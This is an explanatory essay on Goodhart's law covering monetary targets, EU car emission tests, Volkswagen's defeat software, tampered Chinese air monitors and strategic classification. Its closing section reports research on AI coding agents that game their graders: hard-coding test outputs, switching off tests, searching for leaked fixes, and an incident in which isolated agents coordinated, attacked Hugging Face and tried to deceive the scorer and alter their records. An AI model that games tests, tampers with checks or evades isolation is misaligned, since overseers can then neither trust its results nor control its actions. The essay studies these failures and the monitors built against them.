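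Both cases suggest that changes in banking did more damage than the targets. Some of those changes had little to do with £M3. For example, ministers ended the restrictions on moving money abroad because they favoured free markets and wanted to relieve upward pressure on the pound. A relationship that breaks for such reasons would have broken even if nobody had used it as a target, so it is doubtful that Goodhart's law explains the break. M0 is not a clean counterexample, though, because the government set interest rates mostly by watching the exchange rate, so M0 was never under much pressure. Hotson thinks £M3 might also have survived as a target if the Conservatives had kept Labour's looser system.

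Nobody knows how a Divisia index would behave as a target, because Britain has used it only as an indicator. It would be harder to manipulate by overfunding. In the two-asset example, the government could cancel the 12.5% growth in the simple total by selling savers £25 billion of bonds, but this would lower the Divisia index by only about 4 percentage points. But a Divisia target would have lacked the accounting link to government borrowing that made £M3 attractive to the Treasury.

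Changes in banking can also distort the Divisia index. If banks in the example start paying 5% on current accounts, the weight of those accounts at the start of the year falls from 77% to 63%, even though people can pay with them as easily as before. The Bank notes that when British banks began paying interest on current accounts, they also introduced service charges, so the user cost fell more than the true cost to customers.

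The choice of benchmark is also open to argument. Some British deposits paid more than the Bank's benchmark asset, which would have given them negative weights, so the Bank added 2 percentage points to the benchmark rate. In the two-asset example, the same adjustment turns a 3% fall in the index into a 3% rise. The effect was much smaller in practice, and the Bank's different versions of the index stayed closer to each other than to any simple total. The Bank changed its method of choosing the benchmark in 2005 (Hancock 2005, *Divisia money*). Statisticians can revise an indicator like this without much trouble, but if the index were a target, a government about to miss it would have a reason to ask for a revision.

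## Car emission tests and city air monitors

British ministers who missed a money-supply target lost some credibility. European carmakers that miss a CO2 target pay fines, and Chinese officials whose cities have dirty air may miss a promotion. The carmakers and officials therefore have a strong reason to improve their measured results, whether or not the air gets cleaner.

*False reporting* means tampering with the instrument or giving a number that a working instrument did not produce. *Fitting to the test* means polluting less under measured conditions than under others. *Real improvement* means polluting less everywhere. Europe and China each replaced a weak measurement with a better one, and records from before and after each change show which of these responses it reduced.

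### Europe's laboratory test

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, a laboratory runs a car on rollers and measures its CO2 emissions. Until 2017 the laboratory followed the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a gentle drive of 11 km in 20 minutes. Carmakers could legally send a light version of the model, pump up its tyres and charge its battery before the test.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compares these official figures with the fuel use that drivers log on a German website, Spritmonitor.de. The *gap* is the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official figure. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports a gap of 4% for cars registered in 2001 and a peak of about 37% for those registered in 2016. Another ICCT series has a higher figure, 42% (announcement reprinted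 in Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*).

A growing gap between official emissions and emissions on the road makes progress look faster than it is. Between 2009, when the EU adopted its CO2 standards for cars, and 2020, average official emissions fell by 26%, but emissions on the road fell by only 12%. A constant gap would do little harm, because regulators could add the same percentage to every official figure.

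The standards can't explain all of the growth. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024), an earlier report in the same series, gives averages for 2009 of 146 grams per kilometre in the laboratory and 172 on the road, already a gap of about 18%. So the gap grew by roughly 1.7 percentage points a year before the standards and 2.7 points a year from then until 2016. Before 2009, carmakers had made voluntary promises about CO2 and some countries taxed cars by their official emissions, so carmakers already had some incentive to lower the official figures. Part of the growth may also have had nothing to do with gaming the test. For example, more cars came with air conditioning, which the laboratory left switched off.

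### A better test with a smaller gap

In 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which has a longer, faster drive and accounts for optional equipment. In 2021 it began to require new cars to have meters that record all the fuel they burn and the distance they travel. The table combines the results of Díaz and colleagues with newer figures for plug-in hybrids. "Combustion cars" includes hybrids that drivers can't plug in.

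| Year of registration | Official test | Gap for combustion cars, drivers' logs | Gap for combustion cars, fuel meters | Gap for plug-in hybrids, fuel meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | 4% | – | – |
| 2016 | NEDC | 37% | – | – |
| 2018 | NEDC | 30% | – | – |
| 2018 | WLTP | 8% | – | – |
| 2021 | WLTP | about 11% | 18% | 265% |
| 2023 | WLTP | 12% | 19% | 401% |
| 2024 | WLTP | about 12% | – | about 500% |

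For cars registered in 2018, the new test removed almost three quarters of the gap between official and actual emissions. The gap shrank because the new test left carmakers less room to tune their cars to it, not because any car became cleaner.

The 8% gap may make the new test look slightly better than it was. The EU planned to calculate carmakers' later targets from the ratio between their results on the two tests, so a high WLTP figure at the start would give a carmaker an easier target. In July 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, found that carmakers were declaring WLTP values about 4.5% above the measured ones. If that was true of every car in the 2018 average, the gap would have been about 13% using the measured values, and the apparent growth since then would disappear. A more accurate laboratory could not have prevented carmakers from overstating their emissions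 in this way.

Taken at face value, the drivers' logs imply that the gap grew by about 0.8 points a year from 2018 to 2023, compared with an average of 2.2 points a year under the old test from 2001 to 2016. The 2024 report had estimated faster growth, to 14% by 2022.

The fuel meters show a larger gap than the logs do, probably because the people who log their fuel are mostly private drivers. Companies register around 60% of new cars in Europe, and earlier studies found a gap about 8 points larger for company cars. Sampling can also skew the meter data, even with an accurate meter in every car, if the first cars to report are unusual. InsideEVs reported that the first batch, from about 617,000 cars, gave a gap of 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesel. Díaz and colleagues found a gap of about 18% for both, using data from almost 3.9 million cars registered in 2021.

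The gap also differs between makes. From 2021 to 2023, it averaged 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat. All of them took the same test, so either some cars suit the test better than others or their owners drive differently, but we can't tell which from the averages.

Díaz and colleagues conclude that battery-electric cars account for the reduction in new cars' emissions on the road. Between 2018 and 2023, average emissions for all new cars fell by 28% in official tests and 15% on the road. Without zero-emission cars, the official average still fell by 16%, but the road average fell by only 1%. Battery-electric cars' share of new registrations has continued to grow, reaching 18.9% in 2025. The European Environment Agency (EEA), which publishes the data, attributes most of that year's fall in official emissions to these cars (EEA).

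As a separate defence against false reporting, EU authorities test cars already in use and compare the results with the carmaker's declared values. In a decision on carmakers' results for 2024, the European Commission (2026) applied a deviation found this way to every car of the affected family registered that year. This makes a false declaration riskier, but if the check repeats the official test, a car tuned to that test will pass again.

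### Plug-in hybrids and an assumption about drivers

A plug-in hybrid can drive some distance on its battery and then switches to petrol or diesel. The laboratory measures both modes and combines them:

official CO2 = u · (CO2 in battery mode) + (1 − u) · (CO2 in engine mode)

Here u is the *utility factor*, the share of driving that regulators assume takes place in battery mode. They read it from a curve that rises with the car's electric range. LeRaffl (2026), in the data blog *Good on Paper*, describes a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 grams per kilometre on petrol. Its official figure is 40 grams if u is 75%, and 120 if u is 25%. Even if the laboratory measured both modes perfectly, an error in u could make the official figure wrong by a factor of three.

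In September 2026 the EEA published fuel-meter data covering about 9 million cars registered from 2021 to 2024 (EEA 2026). The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) analysed the roughly 220,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024. According to its *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, they emitted 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road and 24 in official tests. Their road emissions were only 14% lower than those of combustion cars, which emitted 169 grams per kilometre.

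The EU's average target for new cars is 93.6 grams from 2025 to 2029. Each carmaker has its own version of the target and pays €95 per gram over it for every car it registered that year. If a carmaker would otherwise miss its target, counting one plug-in hybrid at 24 grams instead of 145 can therefore save it up to 121 × €95, or about €11,500.

These incentives seem to have shaped the cars. According to T&E, the average electric range of new plug-in hybrids rose by 25% from 2021 to 2023 and their official emissions fell by 26%, but their emissions on the road rose by 5%. T&E blames the widening gap mostly on heavier, more powerful cars whose electric motors are too weak. A longer range raises u in the formula even if the owner never plugs the car in. This is a causal failure, and range corresponds to the test result in the heart drug example. Adding range to a car doesn't make its owner charge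 it, even though drivers with a long electric range might well do more electric driving than others.

The EU lowered the assumed electric share in 2025. T&E's *Still smoking* reports that for models that carmakers upgraded afterwards, a longer range offset three quarters of the resulting rise in official emissions. T&E counts this as evidence that the correction led to better cars. Some of the offset may reflect real improvement, but the range increases of 2021 to 2023 lowered only the official figure. The newest fuel-meter data stop at cars registered in 2024, so they can't show whether the later upgrades reduced real emissions. Peter Mock, who runs the ICCT in Europe, told newmobility.news (2026) that official figures remain inaccurate even with the 2025 correction.

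A second correction was due to start on 29 November 2026. One day earlier, the Commission proposed delaying it until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km (Potter, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*). The Commission says the delay would provide continuity and reduce paperwork for carmakers, whose lobby group had asked it to cancel the correction. A committee of member states votes on 8 December. The proposal also commits the EU to regular updates from 2030 based on data from the road. Until then, a carmaker can keep some of its advantage through a fourth response, lobbying against a better measurement.

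### Software that recognized the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are an extreme example of fitting to the test. Their software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to detect when the car was in a laboratory. It ran the exhaust controls fully there but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The laboratory's instruments measured the exhaust correctly, so more precise ones would also have shown low emissions.

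Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, found the difference by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on American roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. US regulators investigated, and in September 2015 they accused Volkswagen of cheating. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

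The ICCT has credited independent tests of cars in use with keeping the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption smaller in the United States than in Europe (CleanTechnica 2017). But American regulators had missed Volkswagen's cheating because they ran their emission checks in the laboratory, where the cars' software could recognize them. Independent testers reduce false reporting by carmakers, but they can't detect when carmakers have fitted a car to the test unless they also change the test conditions.

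Europe was already preparing a road test when the scandal broke. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a drive in ordinary traffic with portable instruments on board. The rules at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later about 1.5 times, partly because portable instruments are less precise. Regulators gave up some precision to test cars in more varied conditions, which was worthwhile because the cars they wanted to catch emitted at least five times the limit. Software that detects a laboratory no longer helps a carmaker much. But the rules still restrict temperature, altitude and driving style during the test, so a car can pollute more outside those bounds. There is also no comparable on-road limit for CO2, although the ICCT asked for one in 2017.

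### Automatic monitors in Chinese cities

Chinese city governments measured and reported their own air pollution, and they had a reason to cheat because their superiors took account of "blue-sky days", on which a pollution index was at or below 100. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection?*, examined daily reports from 2001 to 2010 and found suspiciously many days just within that limit in about half of the cities.

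From 2012 the central government introduced automatic stations that sent their readings straight to Beijing. Stations switched on different dates, which Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022) used in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* to make 654 before-and-after comparisons of reported PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across. Weather and traffic change the air from day to day, but they are unlikely to make it much worse on the exact day a station becomes automatic, so a sudden jump in reported pollution on that day points to a change in the reporting.

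Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings are correct, a city that had reported 100 units really had 135, so the earlier reports left out about 26% of the pollution.

The understatement was larger in poorer cities and in cities with more pollution, which made it harder to tell cities apart. Suppose one city has a true level of 150 and understates it by 35%, and another has a true level of 100 and understates it by 10%. They report 97.5 and 90, so the first city looks only 8% more polluted when it is actually 50% more polluted. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that they had underestimated the danger.

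Some of the 35% jump may have come from the change of instruments rather than from deliberate misreporting, because automatic and manual instruments can give different readings for the same air. A study of the switch measures both effects together. But a difference between instruments doesn't readily explain why poorer cities understated more. Most of the jump probably reflects earlier false reporting, which automation made much harder.

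False reporting remained possible. In Xi'an, environmental officials got into monitoring stations in 2016 and stuffed cotton gauze into the air inlets, and a court jailed them the next year. In Linfen, a coal city in northern China, officials had people tamper with six stations about 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018, and a court convicted 16 people. These cases don't show how common tampering was. *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* (Turiel and Kaufmann, 2021) looked more broadly, comparing hourly readings from Chinese stations and US diplomatic missions in five cities from 2015 to 2017. The Chinese stations tended to read too low when pollution was high, which is when a low reading is most useful to an official.

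### Clean air where the monitors are

Automation can lead officials to reduce pollution instead of falsifying readings, at least near the monitors, where cleaner air improves their results. Axbard and Deng (2024) found in *Informed Enforcement* that new monitors in China led local governments to take more action against polluting firms nearby, and that pollution fell. The effect was stronger where officials had more to gain from good results and where the data were harder to manipulate.

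China's river monitors show how local such improvement can be. A station measures only pollution that enters the river upstream, so officials gain nothing from cleaning up a factory just downstream. He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, found that factories just upstream of stations emitted at least 57% less organic pollution than those just downstream and were at least 24% less productive. The clean-up upstream was real, but a station's reading would be a poor guide to pollution in the river as a whole.

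The timing of measurement matters as well as the place. Some American monitors measure particles only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. Using satellite images, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that particle pollution was about 1.6% higher on days when the monitors were off. The difference was larger when a city was at risk of breaking the limit, and cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. The 1.6% average is small compared with the 35% jump in China. The two figures come from different countries and involve different kinds of behaviour, but the contrast suggests that cleaning a city's air for one day is harder than writing down a lower number.

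China's automatic stations measure every hour, so officials can't take advantage of days without measurements. They can still target the area around a station, for instance by sending trucks to spray water there. Such tactics don't seem to explain most of China's progress. The Air Quality Life Index, a University of Chicago project, uses satellite data that also covers places far from any monitor, and it estimates that fine-particle pollution in China fell by about 42% from 2013 to 2021. The government restricted coal burning and heavy industry in the same years, so the monitors account for only part of the decline.

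### A school that counts books

Computer scientists study this kind of contest as *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a "Jury" that first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person, a "Contestant", then changes something about themselves to be accepted if acceptance is worth more to them than the trouble and expense of changing. The Jury aims to accept the people who deserved it before they changed anything.

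Hardt and colleagues start from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. Suppose a school finds that children do well if their home has more than 200 books, so it decides to admit pupils by the number of books at home. Suppose also that admission is worth the price of 100 books to each family. If the school requires 200 books, every family with more than 100 will buy enough to reach 200, and the school will admit many children who then struggle. Counting the books more carefully doesn't help, because the families really do have them.

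In this model, the school can make the rule accurate again by requiring more books. If it requires 300, only the deserving families, those that started with more than 200, will find it worthwhile to buy the rest. But every deserving family with fewer than 300 has to buy books it doesn't need. The school also has to know what books cost and how much families value admission. If some families would pay for 200 books and others for only 50, no single threshold works.

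Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as here, where the cost depends only on the books a family adds. For more general costs, they prove that finding even an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable, under a standard assumption. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian website, their method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the researchers' estimates of the spammers' costs were imperfect.

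Their model assumes that buying books never changes the child. Miller, Milli and Hardt drop this assumption in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020). They say that a rule encourages *improvement* if people's responses to it raise the true quality on average, and *gaming* otherwise. Which one the school encourages depends on why homes with many books have successful children. Educated parents may cause both, as heart damage caused both extra heartbeats and deaths in the earlier example, or children may learn from the books.

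| Books required | Families admitted | If books are only a sign of educated parents | If children learn from the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Those that started with more than 100 | The school admits many children who struggle | All admitted children do well, including some who would have struggled |
| 300 | Those that started with more than 200 | The school admits the right children, after needless purchases | All admitted children do well, but families with 100 to 200 books don't buy more, and their children struggle |

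The best threshold is 300 in one case and 200 in the other, yet the school's data on books and success could be identical in both. Miller and colleagues prove a general version of this. Anyone with a method that always finds a rule that encourages improvement, when one exists, could use it repeatedly to work out which variables cause which. Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as discovering causes, and collecting more of the same observations, or measuring them more precisely, does not remove the difficulty.

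A rule can still encourage real improvement when it measures only an effect of the true quality. Miller and colleagues give an example in which people improve because raising the quality and the effect together takes less effort than raising the effect alone. Work on one makes the other easier, whereas in the earlier example of the teacher, more work on one task made the other more tiring. Official CO2 is also an effect, since an efficient engine causes a low reading. A test of it will reward better engines if real efficiency is the cheapest way to pass, and a road test makes this more likely by making the alternatives more expensive.

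### When a rule stays accurate under more pressure

The school's threshold of 300 works only while admission is worth 100 books. If it becomes worth 200, families that started with just over 100 books will buy enough to get in. A stricter rule can therefore hold back gaming of a given strength, but stronger optimization overcomes it.

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, prove that a rule based only on causes can avoid this. Suppose that children do learn from books, but that circumstances the school can't observe also matter. Children with fewer than 100 books at home always struggle, and those with 200 or more always do well. In between, it depends on the circumstances. Requiring 200 books then gives the following results:

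| Most books a family will buy | What happens | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Families with 100 to 149 books stay as they are and the school rejects them | Some of these children would have done well |
| 100 | Every family with at least 100 books reaches 200 | None |
| 150 | Some families with fewer than 100 books also reach 200, and their children do well | None |

The rule makes no mistakes once families are willing to buy 100 or more books. This is unusual among the cases so far, because more optimization pressure brings more of the goal and leaves the proxy accurate.

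The theorem assumes that the effect of hidden circumstances is limited, so that enough books always make up for them. It also assumes that families really change what the school measures instead of faking it, and that the school already knows which features are causes, which Miller and colleagues showed to be the hard part. If the effect of hidden circumstances has no limit, a school that uses only the causes loses some accuracy, because a feature that doesn't cause success can still help predict it. Góis and colleagues work out when that loss is worth accepting, but they tested their results only on artificial data.

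Plug-in hybrids satisfy neither set of conditions. The EU's formula treats a long electric range as if it caused electric driving, and data from the cars' fuel meters suggest that this is mostly wrong. The meter readings are a much closer measure of the goal, since a carmaker can't lower them by adding range that nobody uses. So far the EU has used the readings only to monitor the gap, but it has to assess a plan to start adjusting carmakers' results with them in 2030. Díaz and colleagues want the adjustment to start as early as 2027. It would give carmakers a new reason to sell cars that burn less fuel on the road, but also a reason to tamper with the meters, which they install themselves.

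## AI agents and the tests that grade them

Carmakers spent years learning how to do well on an emissions test, whereas an AI model can attempt a test many thousands of times during training. The training strengthens whatever made the model pass. It also makes the model more capable, so a test it could not game at the start may be easy to game by the end. *Coding agents*, AI models that write and run software with little supervision, are a good example because developers use automated tests both to train and to grade them.

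### How a test becomes a reward

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a common method for grading coding agents. The team starts with a change, such as a bug fix, that programmers have already made to a public software project. It separates the change from the tests that came with it and restores the project to its earlier state. The tests must fail without the change and pass with it. An agent then reads a description of the problem and edits the project. It earns a reward only if the tests pass.

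The goal is software that does what its users need, and the proxy is the test result. This proxy contains little random noise, because running the same test on the same program usually gives the same result. But the tests may miss bugs, the agent may write code that passes only the tests it can see, or the agent may interfere with the grading.

If a developer collects many programs and keeps the one that passes the most tests, the bugs those tests miss cause a regressional failure, because they act much like noise in the score. Training an agent against the tests makes the failure causal, because passing the tests doesn't make code good.

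Code fitted to the visible tests is harder to classify. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats this overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a limited sample and the goal also covers everything outside that sample. Selecting programs that happen to score well on the sample is regressional Goodhart. An agent that reads the tests and stores the expected answers is doing something closer to metric manipulation, which Manheim and Garrabrant classify as causal Goodhart.

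Researchers also dispute whether interference with the grading is adversarial, though it looks that way. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Countdown-Code* that "no hidden agenda is required", because the model is only optimizing what its developers told it to optimize. This fits Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra effect, in which the reward itself creates the motive. *The Verification Horizon* instead treats all such behaviour as a special case of a test passing a wrong solution. That suggests better tests would solve the problem, but adding tests does not stop an agent that can edit them.

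### Tests the agent can see and tests it can't

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far visible tests overstate a program's quality. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small program that reads data files (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each agent received a written description and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The researchers then ran held-out tests that combined the features, which the description already required to work together. In a database task, for example, the visible tests separately checked joining two tables and grouping rows, while a held-out test required both in one query.

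The *gap* is

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

This is the discrepancy M − G, with the held-out tests standing in for the goal.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The average gap was smaller for models that scored higher on a general test of knowledge, though even the strongest models had one. The gap also grew with program length, by about 27 percentage points at the 90th percentile of runs for every tenfold increase. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

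Part of this growth may come from thinner testing rather than from length itself. The short tasks averaged 5,100 lines of code and 53 visible tests, and the long ones 45,600 lines and 54 tests, so each visible test in the long tasks had to cover almost nine times as much code. Combinations of features also multiply faster than the features themselves, since ten features form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

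Agents rarely cheated deliberately. More often, they wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces could not work together. As a result, one database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

The worst case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The agent stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

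Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. Khalifa and colleagues reject that definition because ordinary mistakes can also make a program pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. An honest programmer would find the combinations harder too. Stronger models may therefore have smaller gaps mainly because they program better, and the gaps may be little evidence of how willing they are to cheat. A gap of zero isn't always a good result, because some of the compilers with no gap did not work at all.

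### More search and more tests

A more capable model or a longer search makes optimization stronger. In SpecBench, longer searches did not reliably close the gap and in several settings widened it.

An earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues found a clearer trend. Three AI models tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. Their only feedback during the search was how fast each program ran by itself, but the aim was to speed up the training of a whole AI model that used it. After 10 steps, the share of tasks in which the program got faster was 26 percentage points higher than the share in which training did. After 100 steps, the gap was 58 points. Not all of this gap came from exploits, since a faster program hardly helps if the rest of training takes most of the time.

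The researchers also had the models review their own work for signs of cheating whenever the score improved. This reduced the share of proxy gains without real gains from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of problems, about scheduling and packing, the same review increased that share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Adding visible tests of combined features had mixed results in SpecBench. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but had no incentive to, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

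The number of tests also matters less than what they cover. Claude's C Compiler, which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passes a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In nearly all the failures, the compiler failed to reject invalid programs. The suite that guided its development checked only valid programs, so another thousand tests like those would not have revealed the problem. About half of SpecBench's held-out compiler tests came from that suite, so the 14.5-point gap may be larger on wholly new tests.

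### What better tests and penalties achieved

The Qwen Team tried to improve the rewards themselves. Some of its automatically collected tasks were faulty. Some had descriptions that were only a few words long or referred to a private chat, and others had tests that required the output to reproduce a spelling mistake. The team built an AI judge to inspect each task and check whether the tests matched the description. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the agents never solved, so some of the apparent difficulty was measurement error. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three standard collections of programming problems and left the third about the same.

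The team had also removed later versions of each project, which could reveal the fix, and cut off internet access where the task didn't need it. Agents still searched the project's history in 21% of attempts and passed 57% of those, compared with 60% of all attempts. They retrieved a published solution in 4% of attempts and passed 72% of those. These pass rates don't measure how much each behaviour helped, since agents may search for answers mostly when a task is hard.

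An agent that copies the published fix leaves the user with working software. But developers train agents to solve problems that nobody has solved yet, and a copied fix gives no evidence that the agent can do that.

The team therefore added a monitor that read the record of each attempt during training and reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the tests passed and the percentage on which they passed without the monitor finding a shortcut. The totals are the sum of the passes that *The Verification Horizon* reports with and without shortcuts.

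| Problem collection | All passes, no monitor in training | Clean passes, no monitor in training | All passes, monitor in training | Clean passes, monitor in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 77.8 | 36.5 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 74.5 | 50.7 | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0 | 33.4 | 50.4 | 50.3 |
| Average | 68.8 | 40.2 | 61.1 | 60.5 |

The average rate of passing with a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of passing without one rose by half. The total pass rate still fell by almost 8 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated more often.

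The same monitor penalized shortcuts during training and counted them afterwards, so the 0.56% figure excludes any shortcut it couldn't recognize. The team knew that new ones would appear, so after each stretch of training an AI reviewer examined recent attempts for unfamiliar tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. Without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while clean passes fell sharply. The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as the policy improves, so the verifier has to improve too.

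Its results for web pages support the same conclusion. When a judge looked only at the code and still images of the page, the policy wrote longer and longer code to get a higher score. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser produced better results, and the code stayed about the same length. A working web page has to respond to clicks, so this judge measured something closer to the goal.

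For whole projects written from scratch, the team used an AI evaluator that inspected and ran the code. The evaluator sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or excused failed tests. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four projects in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%. With still more detailed instructions, the share fell to 59.6%, apparently because the evaluator could not follow them all.

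### How tampering begins in training

In Countdown-Code, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the problem or switching off the test. The original test checks the arithmetic exactly and covers everything the task requires, so any false pass comes from tampering.

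Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight small models with a reward for passing the test. Only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then gave models examples to imitate before this training. They had collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the roughly 15,600 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer.

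Seeing the examples led several models to cheat that had not cheated before. One of them, with 7 billion parameters, ended up cheating on 96% of problems, and some models stopped using correct methods they had already learned. The examples had little effect on other models, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which still almost never cheated.

The 7-billion-parameter model also seems to have learned its method of cheating from the examples. Almost every time it cheated, it switched off the test, a method shown in some of the examples. A smaller model that had learned to cheat without examples instead changed the target to match a sum it could manage.

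Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, and showed them a few of the tests for each problem. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, an AI judge looked for code that merely returned the expected answers. For a coding model with 7 billion parameters, the share of such solutions rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% afterwards. For the other two models it reached 38% and 17%. This was a different way of cheating from the one the models had learned in training, so something more general than a single trick had carried over. The rates were lower on harder problems from the website LeetCode. The judge's agreement with people was only moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

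Removing the cheats from the examples kept cheating near zero throughout the later training, and the model solved about 78% of problems correctly, the best result of any remedy. This requires an exact check of every example, but only once. Penalizing cheats during training also worked, and in this setting it only requires a program that detects forbidden edits. With a larger penalty, the cheating rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%. Strict instructions not to touch the test also suppressed cheating, but the model then stopped solving problems.

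*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out adversarial failures because its models were too weak to produce them, but it warns that these failures may come with sudden changes that break earlier trends. Yet its largest policy had 6 billion parameters, close to the size of the models that tampered with the test in Countdown-Code. Models of a given size have improved since 2022, but access also matters. The earlier policies could only write text for a reward model to score, whereas the Countdown-Code models could edit the test.

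### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. In a report for METR, which evaluates AI models, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

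The trouble usually began when agents were given impossible tasks. ExploitGym unintentionally includes some flaws that can't be used for an attack, and it is often hard to tell in advance which ones those are. An agent given such a flaw could pass only by cheating.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answers the scorer expected. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, they could probably have cheated successfully with what they already had. Instead, they organized large projects to deceive the scorer, tamper with it or alter the records of their own work. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. It seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

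Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, says this was the reason for joining that agents gave most often in their written reasoning. Others cited solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources.

Checking how an agent got its answer should make a test harder to cheat. In this case, the agents mistakenly believed there was such a check. That belief didn't stop them from cheating, and it gave them a reason to attack the grading process, because a correct answer no longer seemed enough. Nobody knows whether they would have done less damage without that belief, or whether a real check would have caught them.

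The incident is the strongest example here of adversarial Goodhart, although the agents' aims are still debatable. Most of what they did helped them get a passing score, which is the goal a cobra effect would give them. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a simple desire for a high score doesn't explain. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though they tried to hide cheating from the scorer.

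Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long records. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover events in training before July, or a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

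### Able to cheat, and inclined to

A model's *ability* to exploit a test is how often it succeeds when it tries. Its *tendency* is how often it tries without being asked. The two multiply:

share of tasks exploited = share of tasks where it tries × share of tries that succeed

In the Qwen Team's results, the model trained without a monitor took a shortcut on 37.8% of tasks and passed the tests in 76% of those cases. With the monitor, it took a shortcut on 1.3% of tasks and passed in 43% of those. Most of the improvement therefore came from a lower tendency. (Some of these attempts might have passed without the shortcut.)

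Securing the test environment can keep models from finding leaked answers, but it doesn't necessarily stop them from looking. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 difficult tasks after removing every leaked answer from the environment. Nearly every model still searched for answers, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in earlier training, where answers did leak. The results are consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it, because the study didn't examine how the models were trained. The count of searches may also be too high, because it includes actions such as listing the installed software, which programmers often do for innocent reasons.

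*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a similar separation between understanding how to exploit the grader and visibly cheating. Models cheated visibly only if direct probes showed that they had this understanding. In its experiments, both appeared only in models above a certain size. Training models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen the understanding, while safety training partly suppressed the cheating.

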